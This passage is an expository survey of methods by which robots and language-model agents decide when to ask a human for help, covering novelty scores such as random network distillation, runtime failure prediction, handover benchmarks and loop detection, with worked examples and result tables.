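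Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies an agent that has no mentor to ask but can abstain for a reward of zero. The agent experiments only where it can be sure a mistake would not be catastrophic, which roughly means on inputs close to a fixed reference point. An input's distance from that point does not shrink with experience, so it is neither a lifelong nor an episodic novelty measure. If every input is far from the reference point, the agent has no safe way to learn.

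### What the memories contain

| Method | What it stores | When the record changes | When it is erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| KWIK coin learner | Number of results seen and their average | After "I don't know" | Never |
| Cohen and Hutter's agent | Weights of world-models and mentor-models | World weights at every step, mentor weights when the mentor acts | Never |
| Plaut and colleagues' algorithms with a mentor | Inputs with the mentor's answers, and weights of policies | After a question | Never |
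| Episodic count | Number of visits | At every visit | At every reset |

In the algorithms with a mentor, as with advice novelty, a place becomes familiar only when the agent receives an answer there. One answer is enough because the mentor's policy is fixed and its answers contain no noise.

These algorithms run continuously rather than in episodes, so the proofs don't distinguish between lifelong and episodic memory. The distinction matters if a designer divides the run into episodes. Suppose the world stays the same, inputs have one dimension, and a million steps are divided into 10,000 episodes of 100 steps. If the 2025 algorithm started afresh in every episode, it would query the mentor at random on 32% of steps instead of 3.2%. More episodes would not lower this share, and the risk of catastrophe would accumulate across episodes.

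### When the right answer changes overnight

Both algorithms lose their guarantees if the right action depends on something that changes between episodes and is missing from the input. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) summarises one such setting, in which the expert's action depends on both the state and the episode's context.

Suppose a building has 100 junctions and a one-way system that staff set to clockwise or anticlockwise each morning with equal probability. The mentor can see the signs, but the robot observes only its position. If the mentor says "left" at a junction on a clockwise day, the robot stores that answer and may propose "left" there on an anticlockwise day. The distance to the stored answer is then zero, so the robot turns the wrong way without asking. Once it has stored both "left" and "right" for that junction,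 the distance is zero whatever it proposes, and the distance rule never makes it ask there again. The robot still asks questions at random, but the algorithm uses the answers to search for a single fixed policy, and no such policy fits them.

If the robot turns the wrong way at this junction on 500 of 1,000 days, and each wrong turn has a 1% chance of causing an irreparable crash, its chance of avoiding a crash is about 0.7%. Local generalization fails here because an old answer from exactly the same input can now be wrong.

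Emptying the store of answers every night would solve this problem. The robot would then ask at least once a day at each junction it visits, or at least 100,000 times in 1,000 days if it visits them all. This is the right approach if staff set each junction separately, because the robot then can't infer today's answers from yesterday's. (In the variance model, this means a very large t².) But here one setting controls the whole building. If the robot could see that setting, it would need to learn only 200 combinations of junction and direction and keep them in a lasting memory. If it couldn't, it could ask one question each morning to find out the direction and look up the rest. Over 1,000 days, that would take 1,000 morning questions plus those needed to learn the 200 combinations.

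Swamy (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studies learners that identify a hidden context from what has happened so far in the episode. Learners that practised the task could identify the context on several control tasks. Learners that only studied recordings did worse when they had access to the history, because they treated their own past mistakes as if the expert had made them. Even a good learner may imitate the expert poorly early in an episode, before it has identified the context, and if its early mistakes are irreparable, identifying the context later may not help.

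Cohen and Hutter's agent could in principle learn that the one-way system changes every morning, since its world-models can use the whole history. But the signs cause a problem here too, because the theory assumes that the result of an action depends on the history and the action, not on who chose it. This is false if the mentor sees something that the robot can't. The mentor turns left only when left is correct, so the mentor's left turns nearly always go well, while the robot's go well only half the time.

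A lasting record of answers can also mislead when the mix of contexts changes. If the mentor gave most of its answers on clockwise days and staff later choose anticlockwise more often, the most common stored answer will usually be wrong. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) finds that such a shift in a hidden context often makes expert data useless for imitation.

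## Robot policies facing tasks outside their training

The algorithms with a mentor keep learning as long as they run, but many robots use a policy that a company trains on recorded demonstrations and then leaves unchanged until the next update. Such a robot may work in the same kitchen a thousand times without its policy changing. A lifelong count that included these visits would rise even though the robot's ignorance stayed the same.

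The count therefore has to stop when learning stops. It then measures how much the current situation differs from those the policy was trained on. An episodic count can't measure this, because it starts at zero in every kitchen, whether or not the policy was trained there.

RND can measure this kind of novelty if a designer trains the copier on the policy's training data and then freezes it. Unlike the lifelong factor in *Never Give Up*, the error for a given image then stays the same, so a fixed threshold keeps flagging the same images as novel.

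Deciding which data to use is harder. Many recent robot policies build on models trained on text and images from the internet, and *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) points out that it is unclear what would lie outside such data. Researchers therefore train the novelty measure on a much smaller dataset, such as the robot's own demonstrations or successful episodes. A situation can then score as novel even though earlier training has prepared the policy well for it.

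### Solved and unsolved tasks

*Venture* (Yardımcı, 2026) tests whether RND can distinguish tasks a policy can do from tasks it can't. The policy is GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model. One part of the model processes camera images and a written instruction, and another, the action head, produces a short sequence of movements called an action chunk.

The tests use LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. One version of GR00T was trained on the ten tasks in LIBERO's Long suite and succeeded in 74 of 100 episodes there. It succeeded in at most 2 of 100 episodes on each of three other suites, and in 143 of 900 on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 further tasks.

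Yardımcı called a task solved if the policy succeeded in at least five of ten episodes, and unsolved if it never succeeded. This gave 26 solved and 85 unsolved tasks. Yardımcı trained the RND copier on episodes of the solved tasks, with the output of the vision-language part and the robot's physical state as inputs. An episode of an unsolved task scored as more novel than a held-out episode of a solved task with probability 0.82 to 0.84, where chance is 0.5.

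Within LIBERO-90 alone, the probability was 0.81 to 0.89. This check was needed because most of the unsolved tasks came from suites that this version of GR00T had not trained on, so the score might have reflected only the suite. When Yardımcı shuffled the "solved" and "unsolved" labels among the tasks 200 times, the probability stayed at or below 0.61 in 95% of the shuffles, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. For a second policy, π0.5, the probability within LIBERO-90 was 0.95 to 0.97.

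The copier had trained on other episodes of the solved tasks, so any task missing from its training might have scored as novel, even one the policy could do. The shuffling does not rule this out if it left the scores unchanged, as the low figure of 0.61 suggests. A stricter test would leave some solved tasks out of the copier's training and check whether they still scored low.

These probabilities compare pairs of episodes, but a trigger must work on one episode at a time. Suppose the scores for solved and unsolved tasks follow normal distributions with equal spread, and a designer accepts alarms in 10% of the episodes of solved tasks. The trigger then catches about 53% of the episodes of unsolved tasks if the probability is 0.83, and about 88% if it is 0.96.

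The result also depends on where in the network the copier gets its input. When Yardımcı used the input to the action head at the last step of generating an action, the probability within LIBERO-90 fell to between 0.44 and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. This is possibly because these features mostly describe arm movements, and reaching for a cup looks much like reaching for a bottle. They may leave out the details of the scene and instruction that make a task new, much as the embedding in *Never Give Up* could miss a new warning sign.

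### Novelty compared with the recent past

Venture itself trains the policy further by trial and error, and the copier used for its novelty signal keeps learning during that training. Much as in *Never Give Up*, the program expresses the copier's error in standard deviations from a running mean, though here recent errors get more weight. The resulting value, z, is zero when a state is as novel as the recent average.

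Suppose the mean error is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so an error of 3 gives z = 4. If the robot spends so long on unfamiliar tasks that the mean rises to 3, the same error gives z = 0. A robot that called for help when z was high would then stop calling, even though its policy may be no better at those tasks. The car with rolling thresholds had the same weakness. The separation between solved and unsolved tasks came from a copier trained only on solved ones, so it does not show that z would work as a trigger.

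Venture adds β × max(z, 0) to the task reward. Yardımcı set β so that the average episode would earn a tenth of the reward for one success from novelty. In a replay of stored episodes, the novelty reward per episode stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 of the reward for success after the first round. When the running mean started at zero and the variance at one, it averaged 2.3 to 2.9 times the reward for success. The starting values alone can therefore determine whether an episode earns more from novelty or from success.

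In the first pair of training runs, the novelty reward did not improve success on unsolved tasks. Both runs used LIBERO-90, where the policy initially had no successes on 65 tasks. During training, it succeeded on these tasks in 3 of 1,156 episodes with the reward and 5 of 1,106 without it. On the ten Long tasks, which neither run practised, the final policy succeeded in 75 of 100 attempts with the reward and 66 of 100 without it. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12), and each condition had only one training run.

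Yardımcı also cites *Prompt Driven Exploration*, in which a novelty bonus did slightly worse than random variation in the robot's actions. Over all tasks, the success rate was 55.5% with the bonus and 58.4% with random variation. On the hard tasks, the rates were 10.5% and 13.3%. A policy can reach many new states without completing the long sequence of steps that a task requires. If Venture's policy visits more novel states and still fails, Yardımcı suggests rewarding learning progress instead, as Hou and colleagues do.

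### Familiar but beyond the policy

A task can be too hard for a policy even if the policy has seen it, or something like it, many times, so Venture measures competence separately from novelty. Its competence signal comes from the value head, a small network that estimates how much reward the policy will collect from the current state.

A third signal is the spread among several action chunks sampled for the same state. The program uses all three signals to set how much random variation it adds to the actions. When competence is low and the sampled actions agree, it adds the standard amount in a new state and 0.8 times that amount in a familiar one. The reasoning is that more variation is unlikely to help when the policy fails in a familiar state.

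The distinction makes sense, but this estimate of competence was of little use. In familiar states with a narrow spread of actions, LIBERO-Long episodes succeeded 66% of the time whether estimated competence was high or low. On LIBERO-90, the success rate was 12% when estimated competence was high and 11% when it was low.

The spread of actions was more informative. On the Long tasks, for every combination of novelty and competence, steps with a wide spread belonged to episodes whose success rate was 20 to 22 percentage points lower. On LIBERO-90, where few episodes succeeded, the difference was 0.6 to 6 points.

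### Pairing novelty with uncertain actions

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines RND with a measure of how uncertain a robot policy's actions are. Its system, FIPER, monitors policies trained by imitation and raises an alarm if the current episode seems likely to fail. FIPER doesn't need recordings of failures, which can be dangerous to collect.

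FIPER's RND copier trains on 50 successful episodes in simulation or 10 on a real robot. Its input is the policy's embedding of the camera images, which worked better than the raw images. FIPER adds up the copier's errors over a sliding window of recent steps, because policies can often recover from one odd moment but less often from several in a row.

The second score is action-chunk entropy. At each decision, the program samples a batch of action chunks and divides the space of possible hand positions into small cells. For each future moment in the chunk, it computes

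entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of samples in a cell, and adds up the results. If 16 of 32 samples pass an obstacle on the left and 16 on the right, each group within one cell, the entropy is 1 bit. If the 32 samples fall into 32 different cells, it is 5 bits. Variance could be equally large in both cases, although only the scattered samples suggest that the policy has no clear plan.

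FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds. It sets the thresholds from successful episodes using a statistical method called conformal prediction. With suitable thresholds, the chance of an alarm during a new successful episode is at most a chosen δ. Requiring both scores to exceed their thresholds can't raise that chance, because it only removes alarms. There is no similar limit on missed failures, since setting one would require examples of failure.

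The table shows averages over three simulated and two real tasks, many of them with changed objects or starting positions. A missed failure is a failed episode without an alarm, and a needless alarm is an alarm in a successful episode.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Missed failures | Needless alarms |
|---|---|---|
| RND alone | 11% | 55% |
| Action entropy alone | 8% | 44% |
| Both, thresholds that vary over the episode | 8% | 35% |
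| Either one, thresholds that vary over the episode | 0% | 95% |
| Both, constant thresholds | 41% | 13% |

RND alone raised alarms in more than half of the successful episodes. Also requiring the policy's actions to be uncertain before raising an alarm removed many of these false alarms without adding missed failures. However, RND gave the earliest warnings, on average after 18% of the maximum episode length, compared with 30% for FIPER.

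The version with the best balance uses varying thresholds, which the proof does not cover. Constant thresholds meet the proof's requirements more closely, but they raised false alarms in 13% of successful episodes, above the researchers' target of 1% to 10%. The researchers explain that the limit on false alarms holds only under the conditions of the calibration episodes, and many test episodes were different. They also used the same episodes to train the copier and set the thresholds, which the proof does not allow. The results may be somewhat optimistic because they chose the window length and threshold type that did best across the test tasks.

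### New scenes that the policy handles well

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Yardımcı cites, shows both weaknesses of novelty more clearly. It compares RND with a measure of disagreement between two copies of a policy, trained separately on similar or identical demonstrations.

Their policies generate actions by flow matching, which starts from random noise and moves it step by step, in directions a network predicts, until it becomes an action chunk. The disagreement score compares the directions the two copies predict at the same intermediate points. It sums the squared differences, each weighted by s/(1 − s), where s runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished action. Römer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the complete weighted sum equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence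 between the copies' action distributions, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

For each method, they set the threshold so that about 10% of successful episodes would cause an alarm if conditions stayed the same. They then tested the methods in three settings.

| Setting | RND, missed failures | RND, needless alarms | Disagreement, missed failures | Disagreement, needless alarms |
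|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, unchanged conditions | 85% | 14% | 62% | 11% |
| LIBERO-Plus, with changes such as new camera angles or lighting | 1% | 65% | 8% | 34% |
| Real robot, with new objects in the background | 2% | 60% | 40% | 13% |

In Push-T, the policy has to push a T-shaped block into place. It had learned from only 50 demonstrations and failed 80% of the time, in situations of the same kind as those in its training. RND raised an alarm in 15% of the failures and 14% of the successes, so it was practically useless for detecting failure. It measures only whether observations resemble the training data, and here the policy was failing in familiar situations. Repeating the same unsuccessful push might be a sign of failure, but RND does not measure repetition.

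Changed surroundings caused the opposite problem, false alarms. When the researchers placed fruit or a pan in the real robot's background, the policy still succeeded in 85 of 152 episodes, but RND raised alarms in 60% of these successes. When they moved the camera in LIBERO-Plus, RND raised alarms in 78% of successful episodes.

Disagreement produced far fewer false alarms in changed surroundings, but it missed 40% of the failures on the real robot. Which method is better there depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the same rates held for 1,000 episodes, 50 of which failed, RND would miss one failure and raise 570 false alarms, while disagreement would miss 20 and raise about 124. RND would be the better choice if one missed failure did more harm than about 24 false alarms.

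The proof by Zanger and colleagues that RND is equivalent to an ensemble does not apply to these policies, because it holds only for infinitely wide networks. The two policies learned which actions to take, so they can agree on how to pick up a bowl even when a pan is behind it. They can also agree on a wrong action, which may be one reason the score missed most failures in Push-T.

Another method, *EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), obtains a competence signal from a single policy. The policy starts with a random action chunk and adjusts it repeatedly to raise a learned score. During training, the policy learns from demonstrations how quickly this score should rise. The signal measures how far the actual rise departs from that pattern. After several large departures in a row, an expert takes over, and the expert's recovery becomes training data for the next version of the policy. The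 signal does not use a count or any other record of where the robot has been.

### Handing over without having practised it

The robot studies measure whether an alarm predicts failure, but not whether handing over control at that point would be worthwhile. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) test the second question in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, using the benchmark YRC-Bench ("Learning to Yield and Request Control"). A novice policy masters its training tasks alone. It then faces changed tasks, such as larger mazes, harder video game levels or blocks in new colours, with an expert available. At every step, a rule determines which of the two acts, so control can also return to the novice.

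For each step the expert takes, the agent loses α times the expert's average reward per step on the new tasks. At α = 0 there is no penalty, and at α = 1 an agent that always uses the expert earns a total reward of about zero. The benchmark combines scores for several values of α into one number.

The designer has to choose a threshold before the expert or the new tasks are available. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate the test on the training tasks, where the novice stands in for the expert and a deliberately undertrained version stands in for the novice. They then use the threshold that works best in the simulation for the real test.

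They compared 23 methods in 19 environments. Besides fixed rules, such as always using the expert, these included:

- Random: use the expert with a fixed probability at each step, chosen in the rehearsal.
- Confidence: use the expert when the novice has no clear favourite among its possible actions. There were five versions, including one that compares the probabilities of the top two actions.
- Novelty: use the expert when a detector called Deep SVDD scores the situation as unusual. The detector trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point and measures how far new inputs land from it.

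No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments. Random handover beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. The confidence methods significantly outperformed the novelty detector in 10 environments, most clearly in the video games and robot tasks.

The candidate novelty thresholds lie within the range of scores from the training tasks. If a change of colour pushed every new situation above that range, the detector would hand over at every step, even where the novice could manage. It might never hand over if a change required different behaviour but left the scene looking the same.

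However, the benchmark is only weak evidence against novelty detection in general. It tests one type of detector, with a software library's default settings. The paper also gives two opposite rules for when the expert takes over. In the main text, the expert takes over when a situation is far from the familiar ones, but in an appendix, it takes over when the anomaly score is below the threshold. If the experiments followed the appendix, the expert took over in familiar situations and the novice had to act without help in unfamiliar ones.

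Danesh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train handover rules with access to the expert and the new tasks, which a real designer would not have. These rules did substantially better than the best ordinary method in 10 of the 19 environments, but choosing thresholds under the real test conditions brought little improvement in most environments. The ordinary methods therefore fall short mainly because they rely on a single score and threshold, rather than because the threshold is wrong.

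In 15 environments, the rules trained this way did better when their inputs included the raw observations than when they used only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. The researchers conclude that a novice trained only to work alone does not develop information about its own uncertainty that is useful and easy to extract.

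## Agents that go in circles: repetition as a reason to ask

Repetition may reveal failures that a novelty measure misses, such as those in Push-T. An agent that keeps returning to the same state within one episode without making progress is probably stuck, even if it knows that state well. The episodic count Ne records these returns. An exploration bonus rewards low counts, but here the agent should ask when the count is high.

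### Two rules in one dead end

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a building where it has worked for thousands of episodes. Today someone has locked the door at the end of an alcove. The robot's policy no longer changes, so it turns back into the corridor and then tries the alcove again.

Under the low-count rule, the robot asks for help wherever Ne, which excludes the current visit, is zero. Under the high-count rule, it asks when Ne is at least 2 and its last four moves have not taken it anywhere new.

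| Step | Place | Ne on arrival | Moves since last new place | Low-count rule | High-count rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entrance | 0 | 0 | Asks | |
| 2 | Hall | 0 | 0 | Asks | |
| 3 | Corridor | 0 | 0 | Asks | |
| 4 | Alcove, door locked | 0 | 0 | Asks | |
| 5 | Corridor | 1 | 1 | | |
| 6 | Alcove | 1 | 2 | | |
| 7 | Corridor | 2 | 3 | | |
| 8 | Alcove | 2 | 4 | | Asks |
| 9 | Corridor | 3 | 5 | | Asks |
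| 10 | Alcove | 3 | 6 | | Asks |

Under the low-count rule, the robot asks three times before it has a problem. Its fourth request comes at the right place, but it would have asked there even if the door had been open. It then goes round the loop without asking again. The next day it makes the same unnecessary requests, like the robot that used the *Never Give Up* bonus on a familiar route.

Under the high-count rule, the robot tries the door three times and then asks until someone helps. It wastes four moves. A robot that asked only where its lifelong count was low would never ask, because it knows all four places.

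The high-count rule needs both of its conditions. If it used only the count, a robot that crossed the hall repeatedly to deliver parcels to new rooms would ask unnecessarily. If it used only the progress condition, the robot would ask on its way home, after four moves through places it had already crossed once that day.

### How often a loop means failure

Language-model agents, which act through tool calls such as a search or a command, often go in circles too. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a looping action as a call that the agent has already made in the same episode, with the same arguments and the same result, so the repeat gives it no new information.

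Six models attempted coding problems using tool calls. On average, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% without one. The difference was large for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed 48% of runs with a loop and 12% without. It was smaller for Qwen3-8B, a small model that fails most of these tasks anyway, with failure rates of 85% and 68%.

Difficult tasks may cause both loops and failures, so these figures don't show that loops cause failure. A training experiment helps to distinguish these explanations. Chen and colleagues trained models to prefer the action that had eventually broken a loop over the one that continued it. The share of tasks in which Qwen3-8B looped fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. In two larger models, success rose by about seven percentage points. Loops in Qwen3-8B therefore seem to have been mostly a symptom of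 another problem. An agent can still treat a loop as a reason to ask for help, provided that the person who answers can fix that problem.

The agent may not notice that it is looping, because these models often summarise their history to save space. When researchers deleted the record of the latest call, Qwen3-8B repeated the call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the record was in place. A counter outside the model's memory avoids this problem.

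*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent, OPENDEV, with a counter of this kind. It compares the tool and arguments of each call with those of recent calls. If the same call appears three times among the last 20, the program skips it and warns the model. If the model makes the call again, the program pauses and asks the user whether to allow it or break the loop.

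The pause matters because a warning alone may not stop a model from repeating itself. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) studied small models that operate a desktop computer. After a written warning about a loop, one model repeated exactly the same action 61.5% of the time.

A window of 20 calls also misses long cycles. If an agent cycles through ten or more different calls, none of them appears more than twice in the window, so the program never intervenes.

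### When help is worth its cost

A fixed rule treats all loops alike, although help may be useful in only some of them. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a "helper" to decide when an intervention is worth using. Their agent is a small language model that carries out simulated household tasks from text descriptions. For example, it may have to find an object that someone has moved, with only an ambiguous hint. At each step, the helper either lets the agent continue or hands that step to a better-trained model or a search that considers up to five actions and picks the best.

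An obvious trigger would be a low estimated chance of success. Min and colleagues found that this worked poorly for help with single steps. One good step raised the estimate above the threshold, the agent took over again, and it soon got back into trouble. The helper therefore has to consider what happens after the intervention. Its training has four stages:

1. The researchers run the training tasks and call for help at random, at rates from never to always. They record which states follow which, with and without help. A separate model learns to estimate the chance of success.
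2. They set a price r for each intervention, with success worth 1. The value of a state is S − rM, where S is the chance of success and M is the expected number of interventions from there on, both with a discount for later events.
3. A program calculates for each recorded state whether help is worth the price. The researchers adjust r until the expected number of interventions fits their budget. This takes minutes and requires no further interventions.
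4. They train the helper, also a language model, to reproduce these decisions, so that it can make similar ones in new states.

For example, suppose help would raise the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.6 and add 0.8 to the expected number of interventions. The gain per intervention is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so the helper should ask at a price of 0.4 but not at 0.6. (The published formula also weights the expected interventions by the chances of success, which the derivation does not explain.)

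The table gives results for the harder type of task, with 40 test tasks. The number of interventions is an average per task.

| Rule for asking | Success, better model | Interventions | Success, search | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| Random, 10% of states | 48% | 1.1 | 43% | 1.4 |
| Random, 30% of states | 50% | 2.9 | 48% | 3.7 |
| Low chance of success, 10% | 43% | 1.0 | 40% | 1.1 |
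| Low chance of success, 30% | 43% | 1.8 | 38% | 2.5 |
| Helper, high price | 48% | 0.4 | 38% | 0.5 |
| Helper, medium price | 63% | 1.0 | 45% | 1.4 |
| Helper, low price | 60% | 2.2 | 50% | 3.2 |
| Always | 68% | 7.8 | 63% | 9.4 |

With the better model, the medium-price helper came close to the success rate of constant help with about an eighth of the interventions. It completed six more of the 40 tasks than random asking did with a similar number of interventions. On simpler tasks of picking up and placing objects, it matched constant help's 60% success rate with 1.6 interventions instead of 4.6. But with the search, it completed only one more task than random asking did with the same 1.4 interventions.

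In one episode with the search, an agent looking for a stuffed toy visits several rooms, then gets stuck exploring Room 3 again and again. The helper requests two interventions, which redirect the agent, and it completes the task. This is only one example, and the helper's timing with this kind of help was hardly better than chance overall.

The helper takes the current state as input and reproduces a decision about whether help is worth requesting, without counting visits. The calculation behind those decisions does use counts, but only to estimate probabilities from how often one state followed another in the training runs.

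An episodic count does appear inside the search. It scores each action as

Q + 0.25 × √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

where Q is a learned estimate of how well the action suits the state, N(s) is the number of visits to the state in the current task, and N(s, a) is the number of times the action has come up there. If N(s) is 10, an action that has come up eight times gets a bonus of 0.13, and one that has come up once gets 0.38. The count therefore affects what the agent does once it has asked, and it does so as an ordinary exploration bonus.

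### A robot that measures its own progress

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, give their robot direct measurements of its progress. The robot explores an area while a person supervises from a distance. When it sends an alert, the person can mark a point on the map for it to drive to. A neural network decides when to send alerts, using a sliding window of recent measurements:

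| Input | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Speed and change of position | Recent movement |
| Explored area | Ground covered since the mission began |
| Time since the last alert | Recent contact with the supervisor |
| Local map of obstacles | The robot's present surroundings |

All these inputs describe the current episode. Explored area is the closest to an episodic visit record, because it grows only when the robot covers ground for the first time in that mission. If the robot keeps moving and the area stays the same, it is revisiting places it has already covered. Earlier missions influence the decision only through what the network learned in training, and no input records how often the robot has visited a place over its lifetime.

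The network was trained by offline reinforcement learning on recordings of 134 simulated missions. It earns 1 point when the explored area grows and loses 1 when it does not. An alert earns between 6 and 11 points if the person intervenes and the robot then covers new ground, and loses a point if the intervention brings no progress. If nobody responds, the alert earns a point if the robot stays stuck and loses one if the robot gets going by itself. The training method lowers the estimated value of choices that are rare in the recordings. Two extra outputs are trained to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how useful help would be.

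This reward credits the person with all the new ground covered after an intervention, including ground the robot might have reached alone. Jiang and colleagues therefore replayed 40 simulated situations with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help.

In the main test, 20 people each supervised a real four-legged robot for three ten-minute sessions while also checking its object labels. One session had no alerts, one used the learned policy, and one used a fixed rule much like the high-count rule but without a count. The fixed rule sent an alert if the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres for more than 12 seconds, or if the explored area had not grown for 10 seconds.

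| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored area (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy interrupted people about every 56 seconds instead of every 35, and the robot explored more. Trust in the robot did not differ significantly between sessions.

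A simpler method may achieve much of the gain. In simulations with expert supervisors, the robot explored 199 square metres with the fixed rule, 232 with the learned policy, and 224 with LinUCB, which uses the same inputs but considers only the immediate result of an alert. The test with real people did not include LinUCB.

### When repetition is part of the job

A robot wiping a table has to pass over the same spot many times, so the high-count rule would make it ask for help even when the job was going well. The rule therefore needs a measure of progress that suits the task, such as how much of the table is clean.

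The same problem arises in programming, where an agent may run the same tests after every change to its code. OPENDEV's counter ignores the results of calls, so the third test run within 20 calls counts as a loop even if the agent has fixed a bug each time. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, 29.9% of Qwen3-8B's repeated calls returned new information. Comparing results avoids those false alarms, but it can miss real loops, because a timestamp in the output would make every result look new.

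Lee and Choi tested how sensitive a loop detector should be. Their program flags an action on its third occurrence among recent actions, then prompts the model to judge whether it is stuck. If so, the model must choose a different action. This method raised one model's success rate from 32.8% to 34.8%. When the program flagged the second occurrence instead, the rate was only 33.0%. Lee and Choi suggest that the more sensitive detector interrupted useful repetition. The difference is not much larger than the variation between runs, but waiting for a fourth or fifth occurrence did no harm.

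Because episodic counts reset after each episode, they also fail to detect loops that span several episodes. Suppose each episode lasts a day, and a robot tries to open a safe once per episode and always fails. Its episodic count for the safe never reaches 2. To detect the loop, the robot would need a record of failed attempts that persists across episodes.

### The first mistake

A count of repeats cannot predict an irreversible mistake that happens on the first visit. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off a table and cannot get it back.

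Suppose the alcove in the delivery example had an open stairwell instead of a locked door. The robot would fall at step 4, when Ne was still zero, so the high-count rule would not make it ask first. Under the low-count rule it would have asked, but only because it asks at every place it has not yet entered that day. If the program counted every time step as a visit, the robot would eventually call someone to pick it up under the high-count rule, but only after it had fallen.

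The algorithm in *When to Ask for Help* learns to recognise and avoid irreversible states, and the agent asks for help if it enters one anyway. This addresses the danger more directly than counting how often the agent returns to a state, but the algorithm presumably needs some examples of irreversible states to learn from.
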